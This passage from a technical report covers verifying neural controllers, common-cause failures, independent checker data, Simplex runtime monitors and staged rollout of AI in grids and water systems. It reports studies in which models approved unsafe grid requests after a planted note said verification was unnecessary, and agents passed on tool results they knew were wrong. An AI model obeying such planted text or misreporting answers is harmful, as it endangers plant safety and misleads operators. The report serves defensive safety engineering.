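The paper describes this as the first successful verification of all the operational constraints for networks of this kind. That is true in that every type of constraint got a proved bound, but most of the bounds are above zero, so they do not prove that the network respects the limits. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can cap a generator setting that is too high. This protects the generator, but another one then has to supply the missing power, which changes the flows on the lines, so the capped plan would need its own check.

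For ordinary dispatch every five minutes, a control room has time to check each plan with a solver, so it doesn't need a proof about the neural network. The proved bounds are more useful for comparing networks before buying one, or for deciding how far to trust a fast screening tool. They no longer hold if any demand exceeds its nominal value, so a runtime monitor has to check for this.

### Controllers in a feedback loop

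In a feedback loop, a tank can slowly overflow even when every pump command is within limits. Reachability analysis can bound the system's possible states for a number of steps, but the bounds get looser with each step. Engineers therefore often look for a certificate, a function of the plant's state that turns a check of one step into a guarantee about all later ones.

A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If x is the current state, π the controller and f the plant model that gives the next state, the condition is

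V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x) for every state x in the region,

where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose x is the error in a tank's water level and V = x². If the controller always cuts the error to at most 80 per cent of its previous size each minute, V falls to at most 64 per cent, so the condition holds with κ = 0.36. An error of one metre then shrinks to 11 centimetres or less within ten minutes, and it keeps shrinking. Engineers also have to show that the state never leaves the region in which they checked the condition.

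A barrier function is used to keep the plant in safe states without requiring it to settle anywhere. The function is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, and the condition limits how fast the plant may approach that edge. For a tank, the barrier function could be the room left before it overflows. If the condition limits the filling rate to half the remaining room per hour, the tank may fill at up to 200 cubic metres an hour when 400 cubic metres are left, and at up to 20 when 40 are left. A tank filled within this limit can get closer and closer to full but never overflows.

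Nobody can write such a function by hand for a complicated plant. Engineers can instead train a second neural network to serve as V, often together with the controller, and have a verifier check the condition. When the verifier finds a state where V doesn't fall fast enough, the engineers add that state to the training data, retrain, and check again.

Directly proving that a neural controller keeps a power grid stable may be infeasible. ARIA considers learned certificates promising for power grids because checking a certificate is far easier than finding one.

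The examples so far are much smaller than a power grid. In the verifier competition's benchmarks for certificates, the controlled systems have between two and six state variables, and the networks have between 275 and about 4,000 parameters (learned numbers). One way to check a certificate is to divide each variable's range into pieces and check every resulting box. Ten pieces per variable gives a million boxes for six variables, which is manageable, but 10¹⁰⁰ for 100 variables. Verifiers use more efficient splits, but extra variables still make verification much harder.

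In one of the benchmarks, the plant model for a small drone is itself a neural network trained to imitate the drone's movements, so a successful proof applies to that network and not necessarily to the drone. Li and colleagues describe a version of the Lyapunov condition that allows for disturbances, such as gusts of wind, up to a fixed size. Engineers could use the same allowance for errors in the plant model, but they would need evidence that the errors stay below that size.

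### How large a network can be

In the 2026 verifier competition, the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182. Participants propose the benchmarks and vote on which to include, so the checks tend to suit the tools.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for controllers | 275 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
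| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| AC optimal power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |

The range of inputs checked matters as much as the size of the network. The VGG16 check covers only whether small changes to the pixels of one particular picture can change its label. The vision transformer checks allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. By contrast, the ACAS Xu checks can cover a wide range of distances, angles and speeds. An infrastructure operator usually needs a proof for the whole normal operating range, which so far requires a small network with few inputs.

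Even proofs about single images can take too long. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of these checks after 1,000 seconds each. For one classifier, it timed out on 14 per cent of the checks.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a required counterexample. An unfinished tool made 955 of these errors, but the fourth-place verifier made 94 and the winner made one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, made none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning AI wrote much of it. Comparing the results of two independent verifiers is worthwhile here too.

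Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the chip that runs it rounds every number. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their verifier also used rounded arithmetic, so it could not fully guarantee its results. Proving a slightly stricter limit than the plant needs gives some protection. The competition's organisers would like verifiers to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check, as proof assistants already do.

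### Why the proofs do not cover a language model

Language models are far too large for existing verifiers to check whole. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) therefore applied verification to small open models one layer at a time, and only for variations on a given sentence.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, followed the calculation through all the layers of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. They slightly varied the numbers that represent each token (a word or part of a word). By their own calibration, typical changes were 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the region they verified contained no other sentence. The results for the deeper layers also rely partly on a sampled error estimate with a safety factor, which is weaker than a strict bound. For a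 version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41 per cent of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample.

Faster verifiers would not solve the whole problem, because somebody still has to define the input region and the acceptable outputs. A small change in a voltage value represents a small physical change, but the size of an edit to text doesn't show how much its meaning has changed. "Open valve 2" and "Open valve 3" differ by one character but refer to different valves, while two very different sentences can ask for the same thing. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of tokens and changes in meaning.

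Networks also fail to meet some plausible requirements. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token in 21 per cent of cases. Newer models probably do this less often, but if a model does it at all, a verifier cannot prove that the model treats all synonyms alike.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* still predicts that engineers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters. The properties easiest to state may not need such a proof. For example, if a model must always answer with one of five permitted commands, a few lines of ordinary code can reject everything else. To prove that a model meets a general requirement, such as never giving advice that endangers the plant, engineers would need a mathematical definition of dangerous advice that covers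 every possible text and plant state.

Engineers can already prove properties of small networks that work alongside a language model. One benchmark in the competition uses classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, which could screen requests before they reach a larger system. One of them recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. The verifier checks that the classifier gives the right label to every point in a box around a known sentence and its paraphrases. The proof does not cover the step that produces the 30 numbers, so a new paraphrase can land outside the box and get the wrong label.

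## Giving the checker data that the AI does not share

Proofs and checks take their inputs as given. If a grid company's records overstate how much power a line can carry, an AI that reads them may propose a dispatch that overloads the line, and a checker that reads the same records will accept it. This is a common-cause failure, like the misread sentence that made both a PLC program and its properties wrong, but here the shared mistake is in the data, and the AI and the checker may both be working correctly.

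On the three-bus grid, the checker accepted a plan that put 85 MW on a line rated for 85 MW. If the line can carry only 68 MW, 20 per cent less, the plan overloads it by 25 per cent.

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) measured the effect of such errors on a simulated 14-bus grid. With accurate data, the checker stopped all 421 unsafe proposals in a simulated attack. As Rafy points out, this shows only that the program follows its own rules, because Rafy used the same grid model to determine which proposals were unsafe. When the true line ratings were 20 per cent below the recorded ones, the checker accepted 30 per cent of unsafe actions. With errors of up to 20 per cent in the load at each bus, it accepted only 5.6 per cent, probably because random errors at different buses partly cancel out.

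### A safeguard with the same fault

A failure of this kind happened without any AI on the Cambrian Coast railway line in Wales. A control centre there sends each train its speed limits by radio, and signallers can see the temporary limits on a screen. On the night of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted without loading the temporary limits, but the screen still showed them in place. The system's designer had counted on signallers checking that screen as the independent safeguard. The British rail accident investigators' report, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (RAIB, 2019), found that a single fault could affect both the loading of the limits and the screen.

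The next morning, four trains ran without the limits. One approached a level crossing at 80 km/h instead of 30, which left people on the crossing about three eighths of the intended warning time. Nobody was hurt, and the driver reported a problem with the cab display. Drivers also get the temporary limits from a source outside the signalling computer, a weekly notice. But the first three drivers that morning had reported nothing, so the notice was not a dependable safeguard either.

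Engineers allow for shared causes when they calculate the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose a tank has two level sensors, each with a 1 per cent chance of having failed when somebody needs it. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed is one in 10,000. If a share β of failures affects both sensors at once, the chance is

β × 0.01 + ((1 − β) × 0.01)².

With β at 15 per cent, this comes to about 0.0016, 16 times the first figure. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) suggests 15 per cent for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature or flow, after a review of about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. An earlier handbook used 6 per cent.

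A third sensor and a majority vote do not help if two of the three sensors share a fault. In November 2014, two of an Airbus A321's three sensors for measuring the angle of the oncoming air got stuck. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, the flight computer treated any two similar values as correct, so it ignored the working third sensor and lowered the nose. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015), a European safety order about replacing these sensors, records that the crew regained control.

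### Programs written separately can fail together

An operator might hope to avoid shared mistakes by having a second team, or a second AI, write the checker. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) provides the classic evidence on this. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million cases.

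Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases where eight failed at once. That is ten times the roughly 126 shared failures that their individual failure rates would predict if they had failed independently.

Programs from the two universities also shared faults. For example, the programs had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which happens when the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the same one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They caution that the result comes from one problem and fairly short programs, and that it doesn't make separate versions useless.

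*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Forty-eight programs, written in three programming languages by models from several developers, passed the first 200 tests. In the next million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they calculated the circle through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1), that circle has a radius of about 5, although a circle of radius 1 contains them all.

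Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million cases. More than half of the original average came from one poor program, which the other two in a group can outvote. Voting was much less effective against faults that the programs shared, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Tests on a wider range of tasks give a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve models 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five programs achieved 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all five. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors coincide more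 when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. A second model is still worth using as a reviewer, but an operator should not multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will fail.

### Smart meters as a second source

A separately written checker still fails if it relies on the same bad data as the AI. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) tested giving the checker its own data, using a simulated local power network with 123 buses and 26 solar installations. The operator limits the installations' exports because exporting too much power raises the voltage above the permitted maximum of 5 per cent over nominal. Each of the 1,654 cases is a request for a group of installations to export more, and the checker has to determine whether the voltage would exceed the maximum if the request were granted.

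Local networks have few sensors, so the operator estimates the voltages from a few measurements, data from the solar installations, demand forecasts and records of how everything is connected. The ordinary checker relies on that estimate. The improved one also reads the voltage from four smart meters near the points where it expects the largest rise, then tries part of the request before allowing the rest. Xia kept the simulated "real" network separate from the operator's records, which made it possible to add errors to the records and see which unsafe requests the checkers allowed.

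The most damaging of these errors was recording a solar unit on the wrong phase. The network has three live conductors, called phases, and a small solar unit usually feeds only one. If the recorded phase is wrong, the checker predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. With this error, the ordinary checker accepted 42 per cent of unsafe requests, and the improved one accepted 12 per cent.

| | Ordinary checker | Ordinary checker with a 0.5% safety margin | Checker with independent readings |
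|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe requests accepted** | | | |
| Solar unit on the wrong phase | 42% | 13% | 12% |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 0% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage control switched off | 12% | 0% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator one step out | 14% | 0% | 1% |
| **Safe requests refused, with correct records** | 3% | 51% | 22% |

When Xia falsified the solar data, giving the checker independent readings reduced the rate of unsafe acceptances from 95 to 3.1 per cent. But attacks tailored to the improved checker raised the rate to 20 per cent.

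The main drawback is that the improved checker refused 22 per cent of safe requests. All of these requests would have brought the voltage within 1 per cent of the limit, because Xia chose only cases near the limit to make the test demanding. An operator whose requests are mostly further from the limit would have far fewer requests refused. Compared with the improved checker, the safety margin did as well or better against most record errors, but it refused more than twice as many safe requests and gave much weaker protection against falsified data.

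The percentages come from simulations of one network by a single author, Xia, who also designed the checkers. Xia simulated the network at fixed moments, but in practice a smart meter can take minutes to respond, and a cloud may pass in that time. The percentage for each record error in the table is also based on fewer than 100 unsafe requests. The results are good evidence that a second source of data can help, but an operator would have to measure the benefit on its own network.

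### Recomputing the safety claim

The improved checker does not ask whether the meter readings roughly agree with the estimate. It uses them to recalculate the result that matters:

measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ maximum voltage.

Suppose the estimated voltage at one point is 1.030 times nominal, and the request will add 0.015. The predicted voltage is then 1.045, below the limit of 1.05. But if a meter at that point reads 1.040, the sum is 1.055 and the checker refuses the request.

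In Xia's test with the same four meters, the checker caught more unsafe requests when it used the readings directly than when they were added to the estimate, where the AI could use them too. An estimate is a compromise between all its inputs, and this one combined the four correct readings with many false ones of similar accuracy. Adding the correct readings therefore typically removed only about 16 per cent of the error at the metered points. In the example, the estimate would rise from 1.030 to 1.0316, and the predicted result, 1.0466, would still pass. When both checkers were tuned to refuse safe requests at the same rate, the one that added the readings to the estimate accepted 32 per cent of unsafe requests under falsified data, compared with 8 per cent for the direct calculation.

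Giving less weight to all the solar data closed most of that gap, but this requires knowing in advance which source to distrust. The combined estimate also did better in some cases, such as when a solar unit's automatic voltage control was off. The direct calculation is easier to audit, though, because an engineer can check one line of arithmetic per meter.

The predicted rise needs the same care as the measured voltage. Xia calculates it from the export limits that the operator has set, not from the output that the solar units report. The prediction still depends on the records, so the improved checker first allows a quarter or half of the request and compares the actual rise with the predicted one. When the records listed a unit on the wrong phase, meter readings alone reduced unsafe acceptances from 42 to 28 per cent, and adding the trial step reduced them to 12 per cent. The rest were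 hard to catch partly because the meters' phase labels come from the same faulty records.

Whether a source is independent depends on the error. When the records were wrong but the solar units reported correct data, rereading the units' own voltages worked nearly as well as reading the smart meters. When the units' data were false, a second reading from them was almost useless.

### What language models did with the extra data

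Xia also had three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, decide on requests. They could run the estimate, read smart meters and try out part of a request, and every result was labelled with its source. The models read the meters in 89 to 100 per cent of cases without being told to verify. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with falsified data caused a violation. They were cautious, releasing only 68 to 76 per cent of the safe power requested, while a simple script combined with the improved checker released 96 per cent.

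Misleading text weakened this habit. When a note in the data said that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar units and none where the largest rise was expected. Opus approved none. Sonnet's mistake is a good reason to let the checker, rather than the AI, choose which meters to read.

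In a further test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the improved checker as an optional tool. Haiku used it in 93 per cent of cases and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Out of 164 unsafe requests, Haiku had 10 violations when the checker was optional and 12 when it was compulsory, and Sonnet had 11 and 14, differences small enough to be chance. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the checker had wrongly passed, so the remedy was to improve the checker.

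Requiring the checker is still worthwhile because an operator cannot count on every model to behave this way. A script that never used the checker caused 72 violations when the checker was optional. When the checker was required, the script caused no violations, but none of its requests got through. For the two models, the safe power released fell by only 5 and 2 percentage points under the requirement.

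Other tests give less reason to trust models to check for themselves. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models plausible but wrong results from web searches, program runs and other AI agents. On average, the models adopted more than a third of the wrong results from each kind of tool, and 68 per cent of those from web searches. Some models questioned a result in their reasoning, or worked out the right answer, but still gave the user the wrong one. The models in Xia's study may have done better because they had labelled sources and an obvious second reading to consult.

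### Choosing a second reading and keeping it working

Many infrastructure quantities are easy to measure in a second way. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safeguard for a self-driving car is hard to separate from AI, because it usually needs AI to perceive the road. A safeguard for a water tank needs only a pressure gauge at the tank's base, where each metre of water adds about 10 kilopascals. If the level sensor reports 3 metres but the gauge shows 49 kilopascals, the tank holds about 5 metres, and the checker should block further pumping into the tank.

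The water company then has to trace both readings to their origins. The gauge adds little protection if it shares a power supply or network connection with the level sensor, or if the same technician calibrates both with the same faulty instrument. The company should also keep the gauge's readings out of the data the AI uses to estimate the level, or at least give the checker the original reading.

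An independent device can also fail unnoticed. *Buncefield*, an official British account by the Competent Authority Strategic Management Group, describes a petrol tank being filled at a depot north of London in December 2005. The tank had a gauge for the staff and an independent switch to stop the filling if the level rose too high. The gauge stuck and the switch was not working, so the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. Continuously comparing the water tank's two readings would expose many such faults early. But a switch that acts only when a tank is nearly full gives no reading to compare, so somebody has to test it regularly.

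## Limiting the AI in operation: monitors, fallback control and staged introduction

A runtime monitor can limit an AI much as the high-level switch at Buncefield was meant to limit how far the tank was filled. It checks only whether the plant will stay safe if the AI's plan turns out to be bad, not whether the plan is good.

### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call the usual arrangement the Simplex architecture. It combines an AI controller with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have proved correct or trusted for years, and a runtime monitor that chooses between them. The same steps repeat throughout operation:

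1. The AI controller proposes a command, such as "keep filling the tank".
2. The monitor reads the sensors and works out the worst state the plant could reach before the next reading if the command goes through.
3. A switching rule tests whether the fallback controller could still keep the plant safe from that state. If it could, the command goes through.
4. If not, the fallback controller takes over until the plant is well away from danger.

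Sha, who developed the architecture, explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) why the rule tests states and not commands. It may be impossible to tell whether a complicated controller's command is correct, but carrying it out is still safe if the fallback can recover from the result. The monitor therefore rejects any command that might make recovery impossible and allows the rest.

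A monitor is easier to specify than a checker because engineers have to describe only the dangerous states, not every feature of a good answer. But it also catches fewer problems, since an AI that wastes electricity all night without bringing the tank near its limits will never trigger it.

### When to close the valve

Suppose a tank overflows at 5 metres and an AI controls its inlet valve. The level rises by at most 0.1 metres a minute, and the valve takes 3 minutes to close. The monitor gets a level reading every minute, accurate to within 0.05 metres. The fallback is to close the valve.

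In the worst case, a reading falls just below the switching level while the true level is 0.05 metres higher. The monitor lets the AI continue, and the water rises another 0.1 metres before the next reading. The monitor then closes the valve, and the water rises by up to 0.3 metres while it closes. The monitor must therefore switch at

5 − 0.05 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 4.55 metres.

The AI can never use the top 45 centimetres of the tank, mostly because the valve closes slowly. A valve that closed in one minute would raise the switching level to 4.75 metres, while taking readings every ten seconds would raise it only to about 4.63 metres.

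The AI also needs a lower level at which it gets control back. If it resumed at 4.54 metres, it might start filling again at once, and the valve would open and close all night. A return level of 4.2 metres would prevent this.

The calculation assumes that the valve closes when the monitor signals it to. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* describes fuel terminal equipment with overfill protection that depended on its control system. When the control system failed, the valves stayed open and the protection failed too. Sha asks engineers to verify that faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that both always run on time, and that the fallback works despite any fault they have allowed for.

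### Trials on a pendulum and a robot

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tested the arrangement using a small neural network that moved a motorised arm to keep a pendulum upright. The monitor calculated an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the region from which the fallback is known to recover. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1. In one test, a push left the network at risk of letting the pendulum fall. The fallback steadied the pendulum, and the network resumed control.

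The monitor also switched when the network's command arrived late. Sending the measurements to the network and getting its answer took up to 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, while calculating the index took less than a thousandth of a millisecond. To save time, the researchers tested the pendulum's current state and left out the prediction in step 2. Leaving it out never caused a failure in their experiments, because their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, but they advise other designers to include it. In the tank example, the prediction is the 0.1 metres for the minute until the next reading.

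Too much caution makes the AI less useful, because the monitor takes control away when there is no danger. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduced this loss on a mobile robot by giving the monitor several fallback controllers, each suited to different conditions. They did most of the calculation before operation, so a decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

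They chose Simplex over two alternatives, a safety filter and blending. A safety filter changes each unsafe command as little as possible. However, near a limit it can switch on and off rapidly, which wears out equipment, and its calculation may not finish in time. Blending mixes the commands of both controllers, and these can cancel each other out. For example, if the AI steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, the averaged command steers straight into it.

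The architecture also suits slower decisions. *GURU* (2026) applies it to teams of AI agents in engineering and operations, with a rules engine as the monitor and validated software, such as a solver, as the fallback.

### Fallbacks for systems that can stop

The fallback can be very simple when stopping is safe. A train can brake to a halt, and many process plants can close their valves and switch off their heaters. The monitor then only has to leave enough time to stop. However, a train on fire should usually try to reach the next station instead of halting in a tunnel, so it needs a different fallback.

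CLEARSY, the French company that validates track data, has used this principle in a proof of concept for the International Union of Railways. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes a neural network that looks for a clear track in the image from a train's front camera. A separate safety controller uses a second camera to check that there is a rail on each side of the proposed path. It also checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the bends and slopes are realistic. It then calculates how far ahead the track is clear, or returns zero if a check fails.

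CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train-simulator game, and it reached about 90 per cent accuracy. That is far too low for a safety function on its own, but CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) bases the safety argument solely on the controller. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) describes developing that controller with the B method for a safety-grade computer. The work does not cover the full certification process, and Henon gives no figures for how often the controller accepted a blocked track or rejected a clear one.

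The argument also depends on Henon's claim that only a clear track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 millimetres apart. A person sitting between the rails might leave both visible. A proof of the controller's code cannot show whether the claim is true, so CLEARSY would have to test it.

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues measured the effect of such safeguards on a simulated train in a shunting yard. A neural network recognised the signals in real images. One safeguard, the shield, used a map of the signals to ignore detections anywhere else and to stop the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. The other, an output checker, looked for the expected shapes in each detected signal and discarded any detection it could not confirm. The researchers ran each combination 500 times.

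| Safeguards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Output checker only | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Shield only | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Shield and output checker | 63.0% | 216.8 |
| Shield and output checker, but stop signals left unchecked | 80.4% | 247.0 |

Without safeguards, the train was completely safe but useless, because the network kept detecting stop signals that did not exist and the train halted almost immediately. The shield let it move. Adding the output checker removed every false detection but made the train more dangerous, because the checker also discarded real stop signals. In the reported cases, a signal first showed "proceed", which satisfied the shield, and then changed to "stop". The checker rejected the new detection, and the train ran past the signal.

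A false rejection is therefore harmless only if the system is safe without the rejected output. Rejecting "keep filling" is safe because it closes the tank's valve, but rejecting "stop" let this train continue. The percentages are not realistic accident rates, because signals or other equipment changed at about a quarter of the simulation's steps and the network made many errors.

### Fallbacks for systems that must keep running

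An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to keep it flying. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight control software is complex and highly optimised. Its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

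The Texas power grid's fallback combines automation and people. A conventional optimiser normally sends each power plant an output target every few minutes. Under the procedures that ERCOT (2026) brought into force in September, emergency targets activate automatically if no new solution arrives for 425 seconds. The system then stops sending out the optimiser's results. Staff try to run the optimiser manually and, if it still fails, telephone the companies that represent the power plants. Staff also watch the fast reserves that correct small imbalances, and adjust the targets if the reserves run low. Normal dispatch resumes once the optimiser produces valid solutions again.

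Repeating the last command is often a good fallback for a few seconds, but it would not work for long. ERCOT's *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (2006) explains that, when the optimiser failed, the control system would keep using the last set of targets, so operators needed a way to update them. If demand rises by 50 MW a minute, the reserves have to supply 500 MW after ten minutes on old targets.

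In this procedure, only a missing solution triggers the emergency targets automatically. If faulty data make the optimiser produce wrong results, an operator has to notice the error and activate the targets by hand. A plausible but wrong dispatch could therefore continue until someone noticed it. A company that replaced the optimiser with an AI would need an automatic trigger for wrong solutions as well as missing ones.

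### Five stages of introduction

An operator can learn how an AI behaves before relying on the monitor to contain it. CISA recommends testing first on equipment built for the purpose, then on more realistic systems outside production, and only then on the live plant. The water company could apply this to its pumping schedules in five stages.

| Stage | Enter when | Log | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
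| Offline replay: the AI plans past nights | Engineers have reviewed the specification and tested the checker | Inputs, outputs, model version, the checker's results | The checker accepts an unsafe schedule (correct the specification first) |
| Shadow running: live data, no connection to the pumps | Error rates meet the target on both ordinary and difficult nights | Late outputs, missing readings, differences from the operators' schedules | Live data differ from the replay data, or outputs are often late |
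| Advice: operators decide | Shadow running has covered every season | The advice, the operator's decision and reason, the time taken | Operators miss planted errors or stop reading the advice |
| Bounded action: the AI runs one pump within narrow limits | The fallback has taken over correctly in tests on the real pump | Every intervention by the monitor, and every near miss | An unsafe schedule gets through, or interventions exceed an agreed number |
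| Wider authority: more pumps or wider limits | Several months of bounded action have stayed within the agreed number | The same, separately for each site and model version | The same events occur, or the model or plant changes |

In both replay and shadow running, the AI's choices have no consequences. Even if the AI would have filled the tank at midnight, the level it reads at one o'clock reflects what the operators did. Mistakes that build up over several hours appear only in a simulator or once the AI is in control, so the limits on bounded action should be tight even after a perfect shadow run. For example, the AI might control one pump on weekdays, while the tank level is between 2 and 4 metres.

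During the advice stage, the company can occasionally plant a faulty schedule and count how many operators catch it, to test whether human review works. A separate block has to keep the planted schedules from reaching the pumps.

CISA advises operators to set thresholds for reverting to systems without AI. It also recommends giving the AI an identity in the logs distinct from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what took each action.

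The number of interventions matters even if every one succeeds. Suppose the monitor or the valve fails on one demand in 1,000. If the old controller needed them once every five years, the tank would overflow about once in 5,000 years. If the AI needs them every week, the expected rate is

52 × 0.001 = 0.052 overflows a year, or one every 19 years.

An AI can make the plant far less safe even while a working monitor stops all its errors. A month without interventions could mean either that the AI made no errors or that the monitor failed, so staff still need to test the monitor regularly.

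### After an update, drift or new equipment

When the supplier updates the model, the company has to treat the new version as untested and repeat replay and shadow running. It can reuse its test cases, so the second round should be quicker. The argument for switching at 4.55 metres remains valid because it does not depend on how the AI behaves. This makes Simplex suitable for frequent updates, and Nesti and colleagues note that engineers originally used it to test new controllers and update them safely during operation. The monitor may still have to intervene more often with the new model, which would change the overflow calculation. If the AI runs on the supplier's computers, the contract should prohibit updates without notice.

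Drift occurs when conditions move away from those in the AI's training data, even though nobody has changed the software. A new housing estate, for example, might make every demand forecast too low. The checker's rejections reveal drift slowly. If it normally rejects 2 per cent of nightly schedules, the company would expect about two rejections a quarter, and four could easily be chance. Comparing each night's forecast with actual demand should reveal the problem sooner, because it gives a new measurement every day.

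Changes to the plant can be worse, because they can also invalidate the monitor. Suppose the company installs a larger inlet pump that raises the level by 0.15 metres a minute. During the four minutes until the next reading and the closing of the valve, the water now rises by 0.6 metres, and the switching level must drop to

5 − 0.05 − 0.6 = 4.35 metres.

With the old setting, the water could need up to 5.20 metres of tank height and would overflow, even though the AI and the monitor's code have not changed. Maintenance staff therefore need a list of the figures the monitor depends on, and a rule that nobody changes the equipment that determines those figures without recalculating the switching level.

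### Keeping people able to take over

CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The loss is worse because a monitor usually hands control to them when conditions are already unusual. In Texas, for example, if automatic frequency control fails, staff have to choose a company with enough spare capacity and tell it to hold the grid's frequency with its own power plants. The company repeats the instruction back, and staff confirm it. People who have never practised this are unlikely to do it well in an emergency.

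The water company could plan and run the pumps without the AI one night a month. This would give operators practice, test the fallback and provide an up-to-date baseline for judging the AI's performance. CISA also suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other sources, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor or their own senses.

Practice does not help if there are too few operators. If fifty pumping stations return control during the same storm, two operators cannot run them all by hand. Each station needs an automatic fallback that keeps it safe until one is free.

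### The dispute over human review

CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop. It argues that people provide context, catch errors, stay in practice and are ultimately responsible for safety. ARIA's thesis of May 2026 envisions trusted AI in domains that today need "human-in-the-loop oversight at every step", working faster and with stronger guarantees than a human team could achieve alone. People would focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions.

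Reviewing individual decisions adds safety only if the reviewer has enough time, information that the checker lacks, and the skill and authority to refuse. The reviewer must also notice plausible errors, which is the weakest part of CISA's case given the experiments on automation bias. Time is also a problem. CISA warns that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. It therefore suggests using safety thresholds and readings from other sensors to decide when a person should step in.

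ARIA's vision depends on specifications that cover the real requirements, and on either a plant model that stays accurate or a monitor that detects when it doesn't. The fallback must be able to recover from every state the AI is allowed to reach, and people must be able to audit specifications well. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI speculative and prefer to surround AI with simpler systems that engineers can assure. Their objection is weaker against one design in ARIA's thesis, in which the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller is certified. This design is essentially Simplex, and its safety need not depend on proofs about the AI.

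*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents for power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks. It found limited runtime monitoring and inadequate human oversight in all four fields.

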